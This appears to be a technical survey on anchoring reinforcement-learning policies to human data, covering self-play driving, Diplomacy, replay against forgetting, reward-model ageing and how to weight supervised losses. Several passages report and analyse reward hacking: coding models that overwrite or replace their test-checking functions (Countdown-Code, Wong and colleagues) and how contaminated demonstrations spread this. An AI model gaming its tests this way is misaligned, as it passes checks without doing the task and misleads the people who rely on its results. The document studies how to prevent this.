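This works only if someone has already collected examples of the hack and training begins before the hack has spread. Once the policy hacks half the time, the reward's push is 0.75, nearly 200 times that of the preference pairs at the same weight.

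Baldo and colleagues tried something similar by changing the reward model's training data. They took behaviours that the counselling policy had exploited and built about 15,000 pairs in which a response with such a behaviour lost to one without it, with models choosing the winners. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 pairs. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on held-out preferences as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and a new policy exploited it too, mostly through different behaviours.

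## How much human data is needed, and what it must cover

An anchor dataset can be small if the policy can learn the task from the reward and needs human data only to learn how people do it. In simulated driving, half an hour of human data cut a policy's collisions by about two thirds, though the policy also left the road more often. The amount needed also depends on which situations the data covers and how many bad examples it contains.

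### Anchors in board games

The method in the driving study came from research on games. In self-play, a policy learns by playing against copies of itself. This works well in chess, where a player only has to win, but less well in games that reward cooperation, because the copies can settle on conventions that no person follows.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) started with models that imitate human moves in chess and Go. A search algorithm then looked for better moves, while a KL term kept its choices close to the model's predictions. With search, the models predicted 54.3% of the moves of strong amateur chess players, up from 53.2%, and 58.5% of the moves of Go professionals, up from 57.8%. With some settings, they also won more than 90% of their games against the original model. People plan ahead, and a model that only imitates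 their moves plays worse than they do, so some optimisation made it both stronger and more human-like.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Seven players compete for territory in Diplomacy, but they can rarely succeed without cooperating. In the no-press version, they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play, and a KL penalty pulled its choices towards a frozen model of human play throughout training.

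Sixty-two people then played in a 200-game tournament, with one agent and six people in each game, so an equal share of the score was 14.3%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27%, while an agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13%. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began by imitating people and then learned without a penalty for departing from human play. It drifted away from human play during training, so the human data had to stay in use after the imitation stage.

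Each chess model used as an anchor was trained on about 10 million archived games, and the Go model on about 73,000. Neither study tested how much less data would have been enough.

### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, ran that test with simulated traffic:

1. They fitted a model to 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which amounts to about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours. From each scene they took only the movements of the recording car, which an expert drove by hand.
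2. They froze this model and trained a new policy from scratch through self-play, with copies of the policy controlling all the road users. Reaching the destination earned 1 point, and a collision or leaving the road cost 1 point.
3. At every step, they added a penalty of 0.075 · D(anchor‖policy), which compares the two models' probabilities for the next action.

Each run covered 20 billion steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

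For the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards something in front of it.

| Human data behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
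| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds with 30 minutes of human data. The differences between the results with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours were within the margin of error. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose and fewer cars reached their destination safely.

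The policy left the road about twice as often with any of the anchors as without one. With 30 minutes of data, the increase almost cancelled out the fall in collisions, so the share of fully successful drives barely changed even though the human data had affected both kinds of failure.

The policy's driving style changed much more. Without human data, it finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, because the training algorithm values earlier rewards more highly. With the anchor, it took 6.4 seconds. Its average distance from the recorded driver's position, measured along the route, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, or from dozens of collisions to about one.

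On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings, 30 minutes of human data raised the policy's realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset of about 52 days, scored 0.755 but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice as often as the policy with the 30-minute anchor.

### Where more data still helped

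Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 scenes, out of 10,000, in which the car's path crossed those of other road users most often. There, more data continued to help:

| Human data behind the anchor | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | All collisions, recorded traffic | At-fault collisions, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
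| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

A likely reason is that small datasets contain few difficult scenes. These 200 scenes are the hardest 2%. The 30-minute dataset is a random sample of 200 scenes, so it would include about four that are as hard, while the 30-hour dataset would include about 240. A developer who cares about rare situations could collect more examples of them instead of more data of every kind.

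The advantage over imitation was also smaller in these scenes. SMART's at-fault rate was 2.7%, about the same as the policies with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data, although SMART completed far fewer scenes successfully.

The study's biggest weakness is that no people took part. Recorded road users cannot react, so a recorded car may hit a policy-controlled car that brakes earlier than the original driver did. A policy can also adapt to the recordings. Policies trained directly against recorded traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3% in that traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2% when every car used the same policy.

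The last column of the table shows results with simulated drivers that follow the centre of their lane and keep a safe gap. The anchors helped less consistently with these drivers, and three hours of data brought almost no improvement. The drivers follow simple rules, so they are not a good substitute for people either. The study gives good evidence that a small anchor makes driving more like the recordings, but weaker evidence that it makes driving safer around people.

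The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the human data. The policy trained on road layouts, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes totaling 125 hours. Each destination was where a real road user had ended up. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten of these scenes for training, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of the test scenes. This suggests that a coding model anchored to a small set of human solutions would still need a large and varied set of problems.

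### Why the researchers fitted a model first

The 30-minute dataset contains about 18,000 recorded steps, while the policy trains on 20 billion. A supervised loss on the recordings would act directly on only those 18,000 situations, but a model fitted to the recordings can predict an action in any situation, so using it as the anchor can affect all 20 billion steps.

The penalty works like the supervised loss on demonstrations, except that the situations come from the policy's own driving and the actions come from the anchor model. If the anchor model has learned from the recordings to keep its distance from the car ahead, the penalty can train the policy to do the same on roads that aren't in the recordings.

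Good drivers rarely end up half off the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The model still predicts an action there, and this can mislead the policy because the penalty gives that guess as much weight as a prediction based on hundreds of examples.

The anchor models drove poorly on their own. The 30-minute model reached its destination safely in only 37% of scenes, and the 10-minute model in 24%. The policies trained with them succeeded in more than 94%, so the reward must have corrected most of the anchors' errors.

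A simplified calculation shows which errors are likely to remain. Suppose the anchor gives a probability of 50% to a bad action that costs k points on average, and let p be the policy's probability of taking it. If training weighs the penalty directly against the reward, the best policy minimises

k · p + 0.075 · [ 0.5 · ln(0.5/p) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/(1 − p)) ]

The minimum is at p = 3.6% for an action that loses a full point and at 25% for one that loses a tenth of a point. The reward therefore removes serious errors much more effectively than minor ones.

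The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. With D(policy‖anchor), which Bakhtin and colleagues used for Diplodocus, the policy would make the worse mistake only about twice in a million times, but it would still make the lesser one 21% of the time. With D(anchor‖policy), the policy always gives some probability to the anchor's mistakes.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had found the same rise in off-road driving earlier, in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They also fitted an anchor to 30 minutes of driving, but trained on only 200 scenes. In new scenes with recorded traffic, the anchor reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7%, while the share of cars leaving the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. The off-road rate increased with the weight of the penalty, and they concluded that the policy was copying some of the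 anchor's bad actions.

Some of those errors came from processing the data. The recordings contain positions, so researchers must infer the drivers' actions from them. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the inferred actions in their simulator, more than 12% of the cars left the road. The 2026 study inferred the actions more accurately, but replaying them still took cars off the road 1.2% of the time, about as often as the anchored policies did. The match may be a coincidence. If errors in the inferred actions are causing the policies to leave the road, collecting more recordings would not fix that.

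Developers can check the anchor model before starting an expensive reinforcement learning run. In the driving study, the 10-minute model's predictions were close to the driver's action 72% of the time on scenes it had not trained on, compared with 87% for the 30-minute model and 95% for the 30-hour model. A similar test could identify a dataset that is clearly too small for a coding model, but not the smallest sufficient one, because more data kept making the driving anchors more accurate well after it stopped reducing the policy's collisions in ordinary scenes.

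### Covering the abilities at stake

An anchor dataset meant to prevent forgetting needs to cover the abilities that training might damage. Developers often don't know in advance which abilities are at risk, so a fixed replay mixture may include too much of what the model would have remembered anyway.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's own forgetting determine the mixture. They continued pretraining language models on legal or German text. At each training step, the method draws twice as many passages as it needs, about half new and half old, and gives each one a score:

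- For a new passage, the score is the current model's loss minus the loss of a model that has already specialised in the new text. A high score means there is still a lot to learn.
- For an old passage, the score is the current model's loss minus the original model's loss. A high score means the model has become worse at predicting it.

The model then trains on the half with the highest scores. At the start it has forgotten nothing, so it trains mostly on new text. Replay increases as the model forgets, reaching 19 to 32% of each batch towards the end of these experiments.

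The method replayed more of what the model was forgetting. For Nemotron-Nano-12B learning German, how heavily the method sampled a category of text correlated at 0.88 with how much the model forgot that category without replay. It sampled the most vulnerable categories at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data.

The quality of this signal depends on the old data. Nemotron's developers have published its pretraining data, but Qwen3.5's have not, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data for both models. The table shows the results for German. The last column is the average accuracy loss across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

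| Model | Replay | Increase in loss on old text | Drop on tests of older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B | None | 0.407 | 9.6 points |
| Nemotron 12B | Fixed, 32% | 0.077 | 4.9 points |
| Nemotron 12B | Chosen by forgetting, 24% on average | 0.073 | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 0.420 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Fixed, 17% | 0.035 | 5.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Chosen by forgetting, 16% on average | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

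For Nemotron, the method did as well as a larger fixed share of replay on both measures, and the model learned German better. For Qwen, the method did better than fixed replay on the text but worse on abilities, mainly reasoning and mathematics. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. Each result comes from a single run, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Thede and colleagues' explanation is that Qwen had not fully learned Nemotron's data to begin with. Its loss on that text could therefore fall because it was still learning the text, even while it was losing abilities from its own pretraining. If an ability is missing from the old data, the method cannot detect that the model is losing it.

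These experiments involved no reinforcement learning, and the same signal would detect reward hacking poorly. Suppose a policy has learned to overwrite its tests 79% of the time, as Wong and colleagues' model did, but otherwise writes the same programs as before. The probability of an honest program falls to about a fifth of its earlier value, which raises the program's total loss by about 1.56. Over a 500-token program, that is only 0.003 per token, far smaller than the increases in the table. A developer would need to look for the hack directly and choose demonstrations that cover the problems where it occurs.

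### A small share of hacks in the demonstrations

Cornelisse and colleagues compare their result to data poisoning, in which a small amount of harmful data does disproportionate damage. If a small dataset can strongly influence a policy, errors in that dataset can too.

Careful selection of human data can matter more than quantity. Cornelisse and Vinitsky fitted one model to data from the recording cars and another to data from randomly chosen vehicles, whose recorded positions were less accurate. When controlling recording cars, the first model reached its destination 73% of the time and the second 48%.

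The best evidence on hacks in demonstrations comes from *Countdown-Code*, where a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or change the files that define and check it. *Countdown-Code* collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter is common, but about 1.2% of the solutions it kept were hacks. The paper then fine-tuned several models on this dataset and ran reinforcement learning with the test as the main reward.

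Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without these demonstrations, only two learned to hack. After supervised fine-tuning on the contaminated data, others did too, though the effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, and in 85% when it sampled. Qwen3-8B also hacked at a very high rate. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked.

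The models almost never hacked at the end of supervised fine-tuning, so a safety test at that point could easily have missed the problem. They then made about 160,000 attempts during reinforcement learning. A model that hacks once in a thousand attempts would hack about 160 times over such a run even if its rate stayed the same, and each successful hack would make the next more likely. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing even one hack would be only 15%.

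The demonstrations also influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checking function with one that accepts any answer, a trick that o4-mini had used. A smaller Qwen model that learned to hack without demonstrations changed the puzzle's target number instead. The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

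Another experiment varied the share of hacks in a dataset of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B, which had rarely hacked when the share was 1.2%, hacked about 80% of the time when it was 5%. The 5% dataset contained only 100 hacks, compared with about 190 in the larger one, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. Two small Qwen models hacked 19% and 40% of the time at 5%, and between 45% and 52% of the time at higher shares.

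Removing every hack before supervised fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of puzzles, the best true performance of any remedy tested. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter version left the model unable to solve any puzzles.

However, this model had not hacked without demonstrations either, so the result shows only that clean demonstrations don't introduce hacking. It doesn't show that they can prevent hacking in a model that would discover it on its own. The demonstrations also came from another model, and the researchers used them only before reinforcement learning. VARL kept using contaminated demonstrations during training, yet ended with little hacking.

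### Contamination in an anchor that stays in use

The effect of bad demonstrations in a continuing supervised loss can be calculated with the earlier example, in which a policy hacks with probability p and a hack earns D more reward than honest work. If a share c of the demonstrations are hacks, and the supervised loss has weight w, the policy maximises

pD + w · [ (1 − c) · ln(1 − p) + c · ln p ]

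The last term is new. It falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the policy can no longer give up hacking completely. Setting the slope to zero gives

D · p² − (D − w) · p − w · c = 0

Setting w = D is just enough to eliminate the hack when the demonstrations are clean. At that value the equation reduces to p = √c, so even slight contamination has a large effect. The table uses D = 0.5.

| Hacks among the demonstrations | Hacking rate, w = 0.5 | Hacking rate, w = 1 |
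|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 22% | 9% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% |

Increasing the weight helps, but as long as hacking earns more reward, the policy will hack more often than the demonstrations do.

The share of hacks, c, should be measured for each kind of problem rather than averaged over the whole dataset. o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not find a solution. The filter removed honest attempts that failed, so every remaining demonstration for the puzzles o4-mini did not solve was a hack. On these puzzles c is 1, and the supervised loss pushes the policy towards hacking, as the reward does, even though almost 99% of the whole dataset is clean.

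Human demonstrations can have the same fault if a developer keeps only the programs that pass, because people who can't solve a problem may also write code that merely satisfies the tests. It is better to have someone check the passing solutions to the hardest problems and to keep some honest failed attempts, such as a partial program with a note explaining what doesn't work.

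## What happens as the dataset ages

An anchor dataset can become outdated in two ways. The world or the task can change, as when a programming library replaces a function that all the demonstrations use, so that the data no longer reflects what people want. The policy can also change during training until its outputs no longer resemble the stored ones. The data may then still reflect what people want, but it is less informative about the policy's current behavior. Most of the evidence concerns this second case.

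### When people or tasks change

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to individual people's moral choices and tested them on the same people's later answers. For one group of participants, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a form of preference optimisation that tries to recover people's latest preferences from a dataset of dated judgements. The method allows preferences to change abruptly, but its guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the total change.

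The reward can correct some of the damage from outdated demonstrations, as it did for the errors of the driving anchors. If the tests run on the new version of the library, a program that calls a deleted function fails, and reinforcement learning discourages it. But a program that calls a function that still works but that programmers now avoid would pass, so a supervised loss would keep teaching the model to use that function.

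A brief search found no study that varies only the collection date of human data. For preferences, a developer could approximate one by having current judges relabel archived pairs. Because the responses would be the same, any disagreement beyond the judges' usual inconsistency would come from a change in people's views or in the labelling. If the same judges also labelled pairs from the current policy, the developer could separately measure the effect of changes in the policy.

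### Preferences about an earlier policy

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, gives an example of the second kind of ageing. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches, eventually more than a million comparisons, and used them to train successive versions of the chat model. Each version wrote differently from the last, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected preferences on the latest model's outputs before each new round of tuning.

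The developers also kept older public preference datasets in the mixture. These datasets did no measurable harm, and the developers thought they might help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking. Lambert writes that the need for preferences on the current model's outputs is "not well documented", although many technical reports describe repeated rounds.

This mismatch can exist from the start. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a preference model trained on replies from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. When judging replies from the model it was supposed to help train, it agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

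*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives the most detailed figures. Nie, Guan and colleagues repeatedly deployed a model, collected preferences on conversations with it, and trained the next version. The table shows how often reward models from four dates in 2024 agreed with annotators about replies in recorded conversations. Each reward model learned from all the batches of preferences up to its date.

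| Latest training batch | 23 September pairs | 18 October pairs | 18 November pairs | 29 December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points on the next batch but hardly any more over the following two months. The difference between batches therefore mattered more than the number of weeks between them. Adding newer batches didn't reduce accuracy on the older ones, so there was no reason to throw old data away.

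These figures can't separate the two kinds of ageing, because each batch came with new user traffic and often a newer chat model, and users' tastes may have changed as well. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so a change in the instructions is a less likely explanation.

They also tested the age of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were unfinished conversations with users. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, newer prompts led to 10.6% deeper and 1.6% broader engagement than older ones.

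But fresh data didn't prevent over-optimisation. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%, while the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and treated a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

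### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Collecting new preferences is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reweighting the old labels instead.

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only score summaries as a straight-line function of length. If the original policy mostly writes 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Collecting more such pairs doesn't change this, so the reward model pushes a policy that now writes 250 words to write even more, when people would prefer less. But if a few of the stored pairs contain very long summaries, giving those pairs more weight can reverse the slope. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the argument applies to any model that cannot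 fit people's preferences perfectly everywhere.

The correct weight for a pair is

w = [ π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x) ]

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair and π is the current one. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The full ratio also contains the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻, once on the top and once on the bottom. This cancels only if people would still judge the pair as they did before, so the method corrects for a policy that has moved but not for people who have changed their minds.

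The method requires the trainer to know π₀ for every response. The trainer can calculate it when a known model wrote the pairs, but nobody can calculate the probability that a particular person would have written a particular answer. The method therefore doesn't carry over directly to human demonstrations.

In the main experiments, a supervised model wrote about 278,000 pairs of responses, and a larger reward model labelled them in place of people. Training then went in rounds:

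1. PPO trains the policy on 100,000 samples against the current reward model.
2. The trainer calculates new weights for the original pairs and retrains the reward model on them.
3. The current policy becomes the reference for the KL penalty, and the next round begins.

The larger reward model also judged the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with three rounds, averaged over three random seeds. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% in chat. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and the judging, the summary win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 19% longer than PPO.

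The new weights may not explain most of this gain. In a separate comparison with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the KL reference refreshed won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the reference resets discussed earlier. The remaining third could come from the new weights or from retraining the reward model, and the ablations can't separate the two because they don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights.

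The weights were also almost equal. True importance weights can be so large that a few pairs dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could count more than 1.0023 times as much as in ordinary training, and a pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.91. This main setting won 74.4% of the time, while PPO won 64.4%. Versions that flattened the weights much less won between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend.

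Flattening the weights this much would remove the method's main advantage against reward hacking. Wong and colleagues' coding model overwrote or tried to overwrite its tests in 0.09% of responses before reinforcement learning and 93% afterwards. With true weights, a stored response containing this trick would count about a thousand times as much as before, and if judges had marked it down, the reward model would learn to penalise it. With flattened weights, almost nothing would change. Even true weights would not help if the original policy had never produced the trick, because the dataset would contain no examples of it.

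### The age of a reference model

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, directly varied the age of an anchor, although the anchor was a model rather than a human dataset. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 kinds of image in ten tasks of 20 kinds each, with five labelled examples per kind and no access to data from earlier tasks.

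GRPO gives equal reward to all correct answers, even if some move the policy much further than others. The researchers therefore added a retention reward:

0.5 · exp(−20 · d)

Here d is the policy's log-probability minus the anchor's, averaged over the answer's tokens, or zero if that average is negative. An answer no more likely under the policy than under the anchor earns the full 0.5, and one with d = 0.1 earns 0.07. Among correct answers, training then favours those closest to the anchor.

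The table shows accuracy on all 200 kinds of image after the last task. Forgetting is the average fall from the best accuracy on each earlier task.

| Anchor for the retention reward | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after the previous task | 85.92% | 4.69 points |
| Moving average of earlier policies | 84.86% | 5.65 points |
| Policy after the first task | 83.88% | 7.24 points |
| Pretrained model | 82.68% | 9.43 points |
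| None | 79.43% | 13.17 points |

All five runs stabilised the size of the updates in the same way. Plain GRPO, without that stabilisation, scored 74.67%. The differences between neighbouring anchors are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about two points. But the anchors ranked in the same order for accuracy and forgetting, and again when Lou and colleagues trained a larger model to detect objects.

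The newest anchor probably did best because it contained the most of what the policy had learned. The pretrained model had not learned any of the earlier tasks, so staying close to it did little to protect that learning directly. It still helped, perhaps by discouraging unnecessary changes of every kind.

### Fixed demonstrations for a changing model

*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the forgetting in SFT to a mismatch between fixed targets and a model that keeps changing. During training, the model may learn to solve a problem correctly in its own way, but the loss still trains it to reproduce the exact wording of the stored solution, however unlikely that wording has become.

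When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics, its loss on solutions kept out of training fell from 1.88 to 0.44 over the first 1,000 steps, then rose to 0.98 by step 5,000. Over the whole run, its accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, while its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%.

Khan and colleagues take the rise in loss as a sign of growing mismatch, but ordinary overfitting would also raise the loss. Two thirds of the decline on science questions also happened in the first 1,000 steps, while the loss on unseen solutions was still falling, so a mismatch that grows later in training can't explain that part of the decline.

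Their remedy, trajectory-mixed supervision, trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary SFT, during which the trainer saves ten checkpoints and has each one answer every training prompt. The second run restarts from the original model. A quarter of its targets are the original demonstrations, and the rest are the checkpoints' answers. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Source of the training targets | Mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
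|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 42.7% |
| The starting model | 77.4% | 51.8% |
| The model at the end of SFT | 79.6% | 45.2% |
| Ten checkpoints and the original demonstrations | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| GRPO, for comparison | 81.5% | 80.2% |

The mixture prevented nearly all of the forgetting, while answers from the starting model or the final one prevented much less. However, the second run's dataset is also fixed before training begins, so its advantage may come from offering several solutions to each problem rather than from following the model as it changes. A comparison with ten answers per prompt from a single checkpoint would help test this.

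*Llama 2* had reported a similar remedy. The model's third version learned only from the best outputs of the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best outputs of all the earlier versions solved the problem, according to the paper, which gives no figures.

These results suggest that an anchor dataset with only one stored solution per problem becomes a poor target as training continues. But Khan and colleagues tested supervised training on model-written demonstrations, not an anchor during reinforcement learning. Their remedy would also replace three quarters of a human dataset with the model's own answers, which would be unsuitable if the developer wanted the policy to stay human-like.

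### When a newer anchor is worse

A fixed anchor has the advantage that it doesn't change with the policy. In the image experiments, the reward checked for the right name, so each new policy had mostly learned things worth keeping. But if a coding policy has learned to overwrite its tests and the trainer makes it the new reference, the penalty no longer discourages the hack and instead discourages a return to legitimate solutions. Programs that people wrote before the run remain examples of legitimate solutions whatever the policy learns.

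Meta's two production recipes collected new preferences for each version but went back to the same starting model each time, so drift in one version's weights didn't carry over directly to the next. Refreshing some parts and keeping others fixed seems sensible. The reward model needs recent examples because it has to score what the policy does now, while the demonstrations define how the policy should behave and need replacing only when people's work or wishes have changed.

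Even the preferences shouldn't come only from the newest policy. A judge can best teach a reward model to reject a hack by comparing it with an honest answer. Once Wong and colleagues' model tampered with its tests in 93% of answers, only 13% of pairs sampled from it would have contained one hack and one honest answer, because both answers would usually have been hacks. For pairs from the original model, the share would have been 0.2%. For pairs with one answer from each model, it would have been 93%.

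The annotators for *Llama 2* also compared the newest model's outputs with the previous model's, to check for regressions and add variety. The judges still have to notice the tampering. The pairs should also include some in which the newer model solves the problem honestly and the older one fails, because He and colleagues got much worse results when the preferred output always came from the same source.

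## Setting the weight of the anchor

Even a well-chosen anchor dataset has little effect on what the policy learns if its loss is too small relative to the reward. If the loss is too large, training becomes imitation. The loss coefficient alone does not show which will happen.

### What the weight measures

"Weight" can mean the coefficient on the supervised loss, the share of demonstrations in each batch, or the part of the update that comes from the anchor. The last of these determines how strongly the policy feels the anchor. If the trainer adds up the losses over a whole batch, the anchor's pull relative to the reward's is

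w · nₐ · ‖gₐ‖ / ( nᵣ · ‖gᵣ‖ )

Here w is the coefficient, nₐ and nᵣ are the numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, and gₐ and gᵣ are the average gradients per example. The table uses w = 0.1 and a batch size of 256 throughout.

| Demonstrations | Policy outputs | Demonstration gradient, relative to the reward gradient | Anchor's pull, relative to the reward's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 240 | Equal | 0.007 |
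| 128 | 128 | Equal | 0.1 |
| 16 | 240 | 20 times as large | 0.13 |
| 128 | 128 | 20 times as large | 2 |

The same coefficient makes the anchor negligible in the first row and dominant in the last. Many trainers average each loss separately, so the demonstrations' share of the batch doesn't change the anchor's influence, and adding more of them only makes the gradient less noisy, as InstructGPT's extra pretraining examples did. The anchor's influence still depends on the gradient sizes.

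GRPO learns only from problems with mixed results. If only one problem in twenty gives them, which can easily happen, the average reward gradient is about a twentieth of what it would be if they all did. SFT on demonstrations has no such cut-off, and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that it applies the same coefficient to an example the model has mastered as to one it cannot solve. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) warns that a loss on many tokens can dominate an update driven by a sparse reward. The extra loss in that paper trains agents to predict what they will observe next, but a loss on demonstrations can cause the same imbalance.

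### CHORD's two controls

CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for demonstrations unlike the policy's own writing, minimises

L = (1 − μ) · L_RL + μ · L_SFT

Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects where training settles, so μ corresponds to a weight of w = μ/(1 − μ) in the earlier objective. A μ of 0.9 gives a weight of 9, and a μ of 0.05 gives about 0.053. Ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ jumps from 1 to 0.

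Both losses are averages over tokens, so the anchor's effective weight also depends on the lengths of the demonstrations and the policy's answers. In the mathematics experiment, the demonstrations averaged 6,132 tokens, while the starting model's answers averaged 659. If the choice between honest work and a hack depends on a single token, that token counts about one-ninth as much in a demonstration as in one of the policy's answers. A μ of 0.1 then acts like a weight of 0.012 instead of 0.11. If the policy's answers grow to 2,444 tokens, as they did in one run, the effective weight nearly quadruples with μ unchanged.

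CHORD comes in two versions. CHORD-μ lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps in mathematics, then holds it there. CHORD-φ keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by

φ = p(1 − p)

where p is the policy's current probability for that token. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes up the token's score, if the trainer treats φ as a constant when it calculates the gradient.

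| Policy's probability for the token | Push from ordinary SFT | φ | Push with φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Zhang and colleagues chose this shape after two alternatives failed. Training on outside data without token weights made the policy's entropy rise sharply. Weighting each token by p alone made entropy collapse, because it kept reinforcing tokens that were already likely.

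### What the CHORD experiments found

For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 separate reinforcement learning problems. For tool use, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 demonstrations and 5,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 generated the demonstrations. The researchers did not use a KL penalty.

| Training | AMC (competition mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | BFCL (tool use) | Tokens per mathematics answer |
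|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 659 |
| Best SFT | 55.9 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 8,442 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT, then GRPO | 58.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 |
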